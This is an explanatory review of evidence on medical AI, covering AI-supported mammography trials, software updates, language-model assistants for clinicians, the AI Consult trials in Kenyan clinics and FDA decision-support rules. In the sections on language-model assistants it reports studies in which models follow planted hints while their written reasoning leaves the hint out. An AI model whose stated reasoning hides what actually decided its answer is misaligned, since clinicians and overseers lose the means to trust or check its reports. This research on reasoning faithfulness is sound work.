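| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

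AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

### Why interval cancers matter most

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and detecting these, which is called *overdiagnosis*, leads to unnecessary operations. An AI program that found many harmless cancers would raise the detection rate, but it would not reduce the number of interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings, because harmless cancers don't cause symptoms. To reduce that number, it has to find cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening.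 Interval cancers also generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would result in at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the trial doesn't establish that there was any. The 20% margin was a choice to accept, at the control group's rate, up to about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women in exchange for a large saving in radiologists' work.

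Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomly formed groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group (420 against 355). Some of this difference may be chance, and the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have appeared later or not at all. The AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening if the extra ones would have appeared later, but not if they were harmless.

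Overdiagnosis also affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI (76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9%.

Even a perfect reader could not prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same was true in Sweden, about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers were visible at screening, so a real reduction of 11 would be substantial. It would take a larger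 trial to show that the reduction was real, and much longer follow-up to show that it saved lives.

### Routine use in Germany and a larger trial in Britain

A much larger German study, PRAIM, followed the routine use of another company's software, Vara MG. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read every examination. The software labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

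After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and what the software predicted. They then ran a check in which the AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so there could still be a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was in situ,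 so overdiagnosis is also a greater concern than in MASAI. PRAIM is good evidence that such software can work across many clinics and machines, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

Britain's national trial, EDITH, will randomly assign women to one of three groups. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), one group will get standard double reading. In another, the AI will look for cancers after a radiologist has read the images. In the third, it will help decide whether one or two people read the images, much as in MASAI. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page gives a target of 660,000 women at 30 centres, with cancer detection and recall as the main outcomes. The researchers will also count interval cancers.

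The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that tests of five AI systems would start in April 2025, but the researchers did not register the trial until November 2025. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), first listed the trial as "not yet recruiting" and later as recruiting. Nobody had edited the entry in between, so the new status may only reflect the planned start date.

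### What the Swedish result covers

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which was used to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists were Swedish, mostly experienced, and able to see the software's scores and marks. The trial doesn't show that Transpara would improve screening if clinics used it differently. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies of other arrangements, in Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that the difference from MASAI may be due to the software or to how radiologists used it.

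The comparison with double reading also limits where the result applies. American clinics typically use a single reader, as one radiologist points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), so they have no routine second reading to save. The trial didn't record ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI worked equally well for women of different ethnic groups, although up to 35% of the population it served had an immigrant background. Trials in other countries that record ethnicity and report results for each group would help. EDITH plans to collect ethnicity data and examine how each AI system performs for different groups of women.

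All the Swedish images came from one model of mammography machine, made by GE. In Norway, where the images came from Siemens machines, the same version of Transpara gave 10.1% of examinations a score of 10, compared with 7.2% in MASAI. The Norwegian women were also older on average, so the machine may not be the reason. But a clinic that copied the Swedish rule could have many more or many fewer second readings. A clinic that buys a new machine could run the software on its images for a few weeks, without using the scores in care, and compare the spread of scores with that from the old machine. This would quickly reveal a large shift, but checking how well the software detects cancer would require many more examinations and confirmed diagnoses.

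The radiologists used their own judgement when the software flagged a woman as extra high risk. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. It is harder to tell whether low scores made the radiologists less careful. In the first analysis, they found six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 readings. A radiologist who had learned to expect no cancer in this group might look less closely, and any cancers she missed would be found only as interval cancers.

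Lång and colleagues warn that overreliance could grow if radiologists come to see the AI as safe. The trial couldn't fully test this, because its radiologists regularly went back to reading without AI. Once a clinic adopts the software for everyone, its radiologists lose that practice. The clinic could track interval cancers by AI score from year to year and occasionally test its radiologists on known cases without AI. It could also show them known cancers with falsely low AI scores, to test directly for the overreliance seen in the experiments on clinicians.

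Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare cancers. Invasive lobular cancers, for example, can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 with AI and 40 without it, a ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23), so radiologists using AI may have missed some, or the difference may be due to chance. If EDITH's three groups were equal, each would have 220,000 women, and at the same detection rates the confidence interval would narrow to about 0.61 to 0.97. That would be reasonable evidence of harm, although each of several AI systems would be tested on fewer women. Combining results from several trials, including lobular interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), would help further.

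### Testing software that changes

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. A newer version of the software it tested, Transpara 2.1, had been available to clinics since December 2024. Critics can therefore object that by the time a trial ends, its results apply to software that clinics are already replacing.

One reply is that developers can check an update against the version that passed the trial. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, using 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. They already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer, so they could run both versions on the same images and compare the scores.

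| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
| False positives (3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The update looks like an improvement overall, since under the Swedish rule 47 more of the cancers found at screening would have had two readers. But 11 of the cancers found at screening dropped from 10 to a lower score, as did 24 of the interval cancers, while 23 other interval cancers rose to 10. Both radiologists had originally judged 20 of the 24 examinations whose scores fell to be negative, so a high score might have been especially useful for these women. Larsen and colleagues could measure the update's effect, but when they compared the tumours' size, type and appearance, they found no obvious explanation for why more cancers scored 10.

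Old images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to more women who turned out not to have cancer, and if radiologists trusted those scores, they might recall more healthy women. The archive also favours cancers that people can see, because when a new version spots a cancer that both radiologists missed, the detection counts only if doctors diagnosed the cancer before the next screening.

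Checking an update this way seems sufficient when the software's role stays the same and few scores change, provided the clinic then monitors recalls and interval cancers. Each update should be compared with the version used in the trial as well as the previous version, because if each could be 5% worse than the last, five updates could add up to a 23% loss. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for this purpose, and regulators' plans for approving changes in advance rely on similar checks. An update that changed the radiologists' task, such as by removing the remaining reader from low-scoring examinations, would need a new trial.

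### What the marks tell a radiologist

*Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (Goh, Goh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 articles and found that the lack of a clear explanation for AI recommendations was a source of distrust. Transpara's marks on a mammogram might seem to provide such an explanation. Hernström and colleagues show a mammogram from a woman with a cancer 5 mm across, on which the software circled a small mass with spiky edges and gave it 84 on a scale of 1 to 98.

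Like a heat map, the circle shows the radiologist where to look but not whether the software responded to the spiky edges or to something else there. It therefore doesn't meet Jacovi's conditions for intrinsic trust.

Still, marking a location is more useful in breast screening than in many other uses of heat maps, because finding the suspicious area is part of a radiologist's job. She can examine the spot and decide whether it is suspicious. Researchers can also check the marks against biopsies. Larsen and colleagues report that in their earlier study, Transpara had marked the right place in every screen-detected cancer with a score of 10. Those scores are therefore less likely to have come from a shortcut, such as a label at the edge of the image.

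The marks don't help radiologists find cancers that the software misses. Examinations with scores of 1 to 7 have no marks, so a radiologist can't see whether the software detected a faint shadow and rated it low-risk or didn't detect it. MASAI can't show how much the marks contributed to the extra cancers found, because the radiologists who saw the marks also saw the scores. A trial could measure this by giving one group of radiologists the scores alone and another the scores with the marks.

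## Language-model assistants for clinicians

Transpara looks for cancer in mammograms, so a trial could compare it with radiologists doing the same task. Developers train a *large language model* on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating a reply one piece at a time. Clinicians can use the same assistant for many tasks, such as suggesting diagnoses, checking a dose, summarising a patient's record and drafting a letter to a specialist. In Jacovi's terms, each task is a separate contract, and one accuracy figure can't cover them all.

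Language models can also generate an explanation for an answer when asked, but they generate it the same way as any other text, so it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. If a doctor asks why the assistant suggested a blood clot in the lung, it may cite the patient's heart rate and recent flight whether or not those details led to the suggestion.

Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can make the answer more accurate. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, accept that benefit but think developers should stop presenting this text to users as an explanation. The text reads like a person deliberating, so users may credit the model with judgement it doesn't have. It may also be only a summary written by a smaller model. Their case rests on argument, not experiment, and its strength depends on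 how often the chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask a question, alter a detail in it and ask again. If the alteration changes the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention that detail, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

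*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. The researchers then added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| With a wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
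|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Reasoning mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Leaving the hint out of the reasoning is a fault, because the hint decided most of these answers. Following the hint may be reasonable, since a user who states the answer might know it. The researchers used a text search to find mentions of the hint, so they may have missed subtle ones.

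Doctors don't plant hints, but they often tell an assistant what they suspect. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and she includes it in her question. Going by these results, the model will agree nearly every time she is right and about 80% of the time she is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance that she is right only to

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 74%

If the clinician had not told the model her diagnosis, it might have reached the same one in 89% of the cases where she was right and 3% of those where she was wrong. Its agreement would then have raised the chance that she was right to about 99%. The real gap between independent and prompted agreement is probably smaller, because a suspicion may sway a model less than a flat statement of the answer, and models may share doctors' mistakes. But she could not tell from the model's reasoning which kind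 of agreement she had received.

The same study found no sign of a weakness reported in earlier models. Each prompt contained three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question where B was wrong. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Results about faithfulness can therefore go out of date quickly, and developers have since released newer models than the three tested.

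### Removing or changing a fact

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they took as a sign that many of the stated steps had not influenced the answer.

That inference is weak because exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same disease, so a good doctor would often give the same answer even if one of them were hidden.

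The study also reports that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares percentages of two groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The published figures imply that removals corrected about a third of the wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of the right ones, or roughly three answers gained and five lost. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study the closest thing yet to a measure of faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it is small and limited to multiple-choice questions.

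*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that changed facts instead of hiding them. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", it chose acetazolamide again, and its reasoning still discussed the acute form.

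Across 11 open models, 73% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning's account of the facts. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, and reasoning can properly leave out a detail that makes no difference. A low figure doesn't prove that a model reasons well. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 26%, but got only 24% of the questions right.

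The researchers got clearer evidence by altering the reasoning itself. They deleted steps or swapped a decisive word, then had each model continue from the altered text. Accuracy barely changed, and it did not fall when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The written steps therefore seem to have contributed little for these models. However, most of the models were small or old, and the researchers could not obtain the reasoning text of the three commercial models they included. The hint experiment is therefore a better guide to stronger systems. It shows that their reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but it does not show that this usually happens.

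### What internal features have shown

Sparse autoencoders, which have exposed shortcuts in X-ray models, might reveal what a language model responds to without relying on the model's own explanation. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied one to MedGemma 4B, a small open model that answers questions about medical images, to study why its answers sometimes flip when a question is reworded. It focused on the layer that best predicted these flips, so signals inside a model can help identify unstable answers.

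*MedSAE* (2025) extracted features from MedCLIP, which links medical images with text, and used MedGemma to name the features automatically. The paper describes this as a first step and says medical experts still need to check the results.

Neither study gives a doctor a way to tell whether a written diagnosis really followed from the facts in the explanation. Both also needed access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't get when it uses a commercial model over the internet.

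### Sources that a clinician can check

Doctors can also check an assistant's advice against the source it cites. Suppose an assistant recommends halving a drug's dose for a patient with kidney failure and links to a guideline. The doctor can confirm that the guideline exists, recommends the lower dose and covers patients like hers. She is then relying on the guideline rather than the model, so she doesn't need to know how the model works or even whether it used the guideline to produce its answer.

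Checking the cited source won't show a clinician what the assistant left out. A newer guideline might recommend something else, or the assistant might have cited only the studies that supported its answer. The clinician also can't use a guideline to confirm facts about the patient. If the assistant has misread the kidney results, the dose can be wrong even when the citation is perfect, so she has to check the patient's record as well.

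Citations protect patients only if someone opens the sources. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI search summary click through to a source. A doctor about to prescribe has more reason to check the source but may have only a few minutes. A link could raise clinicians' trust even if nobody reads the source, so an assistant that shows the supporting sentence beside its advice would be more useful than one that lists references.

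### Exam scores and results in use

Developers often report models' scores on medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether the medical knowledge behind such scores helps people. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as whether to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any other source they liked.

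On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Accuracy fell in the exchange between user and model, where a user may, for example, leave out an important symptom or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, so developers can't easily replace human participants with software.

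The participants were not clinicians, who know which symptoms matter and can judge the model's suggestions. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old. The study shows that a model's exam score can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a doctor using a current model.

People with medical training have done better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised experiment with 68 students. Those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. In one case, 85.3% of the students using the model found a disease that nobody in the control group put first. The model must have supplied most of those diagnoses, so the students gave better answers but did not necessarily reason better.

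Specialists can also catch a model's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical system from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant *hallucinations* (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses. In one, AMIE described a feature of a heart scan that the scan's report hadn't explicitly stated. Cardiologists usually noticed such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. AMIE also tended to correct itself when they asked about a hallucination. But a hint can easily change a model's answer, so a doctor's doubt might also make a model withdraw something true.

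What clinicians trust can differ from what helps them, as in Spitzer's and Xu's experiments with written explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational assistant. They trusted explanations most when they were shown as highlighted text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. An effect would have been hard to detect, because the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable assistant and 95.5% with a less reliable one.

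### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive of these tests in routine care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get the advice.

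In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They judged 99% of the advice to be in line with local guidelines, but found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of responses. Some errors came from local shorthand. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

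Officers fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations. Their own first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 records, and the advice led them to reduce the risk in only 118 of these. The reviewers found no patient harmed by the advice.

Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, although they also reviewed cases from different periods. Evaluations of open-ended tasks depend heavily on who judges the answers.

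Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. As an officer fills in the record, it shows green for no concern, yellow for advice she can choose to read, or red for a serious problem she must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

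The table shows the results for the main period, from March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which is 18 for diagnostic errors, for example.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
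| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The study's main weakness is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes averaged about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group. An officer who had always asked about fever but only began recording it with AI Consult would appear to have improved. This may explain part of the large gain in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions that the physicians also found.

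Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Because they didn't know which group the visit came from, random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit rather than produce a false one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

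The benefit depended on a campaign to get officers to use the advice. In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as those who couldn't, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the officers and showed them how they ranked against each other. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda had reviewed the alerts before the campaign and found them generally good. But coaching and rankings would also raise compliance with a worse model, so a clinic that uses them has to keep checking that the advice is good.

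The colours were informative for some tasks but not others. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. An officer could reasonably take a red diagnosis alert seriously, but she had no reason to be reassured by a green light on her choice of tests.

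### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial at 16 Penda clinics with patients' recovery as its main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

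Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the ratio of AI to control patients varied between clinics. One clinic, for example, treated 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

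The trial could not have detected a small benefit because the researchers designed it to detect whether failures fell by half, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely and a modest one remains possible. They calculate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients.

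AI Consult again improved the notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had used it. But it made no clear difference to whether patients with selected conditions got the right antibiotics or malaria drugs. The improvement in the notes may therefore have reflected better record-keeping more than better care, although the prescribing results came from few patients.

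Officers may also have missed much of the benefit by not following good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in 28% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial used no incentives to encourage uptake.

The control group may also have been unusually good. In the earlier study, officers with AI Consult made fewer mistakes that triggered a red alert as the weeks passed. If the new randomisation put some of them in the control group, they would have kept that improvement, making AI Consult look less useful than it was.

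The evidence supports relying on this version of AI Consult to improve notes, but not yet to help patients recover. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled main outcome for trials of such a general tool, because a measure for one disease would capture little of what it does and deaths are too rare to use in most trials.

### Different answers and changing models

A sepsis model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data. A language model may not, because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much. If the model gives candidate i a score of zᵢ, then at temperature T

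probability of i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, which the Kenyan trial used, the first candidate's probability would be about 98%. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not more accurate if the more probable candidate is wrong.

Evaluators handle random variation in a model's answers in different ways. Xu and colleagues always took the most probable text, which makes results easier to reproduce. Afolabi and colleagues kept the default settings because ordinary users do. This is more realistic, but some answers that changed after they removed a fact might have changed by chance.

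Asking a model each test question several times would help show whether its errors are consistent. A score of 90% could mean that the model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, or that it has a 90% chance of getting each question right. In the first case, repeating a question would change nothing, and the agreement might make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. In the second, asking five times and taking the most common answer would raise accuracy to about 99%. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 exam questions, adds that consistent answers, and even agreement between models, can hide reasoning that differs or that a model made up after answering. It also recommends testing whether harmless rewording changes the answer.

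It can be hard to tell whether an assistant's advice changed at random or in response to new information. One officer at Penda complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". But AI Consult runs again whenever an officer completes an important part of the record, so some of those changes may have been reasonable.

A supplier can also replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name or screen, and a clinician might not notice even if the new model were worse. Penda can easily switch the model behind AI Consult, and it rewrote its instructions to the model during the first month of the 2025 study. A hospital therefore has to test a specific combination of model, settings and instructions. The trial's researchers recorded all three, including the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and describe their results as a benchmark for that time.

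Penda already has a way to check an update before using it. AI Consult ran in a *shadow mode* for officers without access, with its advice hidden as in a silent trial. A clinic could run a new version this way alongside the current one and have physicians review the cases where the colours differed. Penda's system handled more than 8,000 requests a day, so if 2% of the colours changed, physicians could sample from more than 160 cases on the first day. They would also need to review some cases where the colours matched, because the advice behind the same red alert could be quite different.

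## What American and European rules ask for

Whether a developer must show regulators that an assistant like AI Consult works depends on how the law classifies it. In the United States, decision-support software can avoid review as a medical device if, among other things, doctors can examine the reasons for its recommendations. Software that doesn't qualify for this exemption goes through a review based mainly on performance. American law therefore allows understanding to replace testing in some cases, while the European Union's AI Act requires some understanding and some testing for the medical AI it covers.

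### The four criteria of the Cures Act

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
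2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a published guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

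The first criterion makes every program that analyzes X-rays or mammograms a device, however well it explains its output. Exempt software can use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which counts as medical information, but not repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which count as a pattern. It can also use a radiologist's written report, but not the image the report describes.

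The fourth criterion favors software meant to provide intrinsic trust. It depends on the maker's intent, so the maker doesn't have to show that doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations or that reviewing it helps them notice mistakes. The FDA doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale, but the government can bring a product back under device law, after a comment period, if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

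The FDA uses "basis" to mean more than an explanation of one output. It recommends that the maker describe in plain language the software's intended patients, required inputs and general method, the data used to develop it, and the results of the studies that validated it. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the individual patient, which would help a doctor catch a mistyped potassium level.

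Much of the information on this list is extrinsic evidence. A doctor who reads it learns whom the developers studied and how well the software performed, but she may learn little about how it reached a particular patient's result. The description of the method can be as general as "statistical modeling". An opaque model could come with everything on the list and still not meet Jacovi's conditions for intrinsic trust. The list is only a recommendation, and a maker may use another approach that lets doctors review the basis for the software's results.

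### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), it added two ideas to the third criterion: time-critical decisions and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) quotes a headline from that week reporting the agency's view that sepsis-warning AI tools should be regulated as devices.

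Critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress had not written and was holding back useful software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and replaced that revision with the current version on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger call skipping public comment unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

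| | 2022 guidance | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives one specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Decision is time-critical | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
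| Automation bias | A consideration under the third criterion | Not mentioned under the third criterion |

The new treatment of urgent decisions makes more sense than the old one, because an explanation can't help clinicians understand if they have no time to read it. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show the distinction between urgent and less urgent uses. It would leave alone software that predicts a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts them for the next 24 hours. It would leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and trigger urgent care.

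The distinction in each pair depends on how much time there is to think, not on accuracy. Yet long-term predictions can be harder to check against experience. A doctor finds out within a day whether a patient had the predicted heart attack, but a tool that predicts outcomes years ahead could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Whether a reviewable basis protects patients

The medical blog DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) supports the principle that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. It adds that the guidance gives sophisticated software more room to operate without FDA oversight, as long as the software counts as support, avoids urgent decisions and "explains itself well enough".

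In another of the FDA's examples, the agency would not enforce device rules against software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Suppose a developer trains an opaque model for this task and adds a second program that writes a reason for each choice. A doctor reads "recent hospital stay, so resistant bacteria are more likely" and agrees, because that is true in general. But it may not be why the model chose the drug, and perhaps nobody outside the company has checked how often the model's choices work. In the experiments on clinicians, explanations often failed to expose a wrong prediction, so her agreement offers limited protection against a bad recommendation.

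The exemption also creates an awkward incentive, because developers with weak trial results have more to gain from avoiding review than those with strong results, who lose little by submitting theirs.

The defence of the exemption is that it keeps the decision with the clinician, who can compare the recommendation with what she knows about the patient, reject it and answer for the result. Many of the functions the FDA lists are modest, such as drug interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and notices that someone has already ordered a test. Reviewing each of these as a device would be expensive and might delay corrections. Doctors also use textbooks and colleagues' advice without a regulator approving them first.

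That defence is convincing when a doctor can check the basis against something other than the software. She can look up a drug interaction on the drug's label, but she can only judge whether a pattern that a model learned from 400,000 patient records sounds right. The FDA recognises part of this difference by keeping its oversight of software that bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". But it accepts machine learning as a possible method, so a model trained on records isn't automatically excluded from the exemption.

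### Device clearance and change control plans

Makers of software that counts as a device usually take the route that Babic and colleagues described. They show that the software is substantially equivalent to an existing product, generally without a clinical trial. The comparison covers the device's purpose, safety and effectiveness, and the doctor does not need to understand how it works. This is extrinsic trust, because the regulator judges the evidence for the doctor.

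The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The advice remains available because the FDA's current guidance on decision support still refers readers to a document from an international forum of regulators with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

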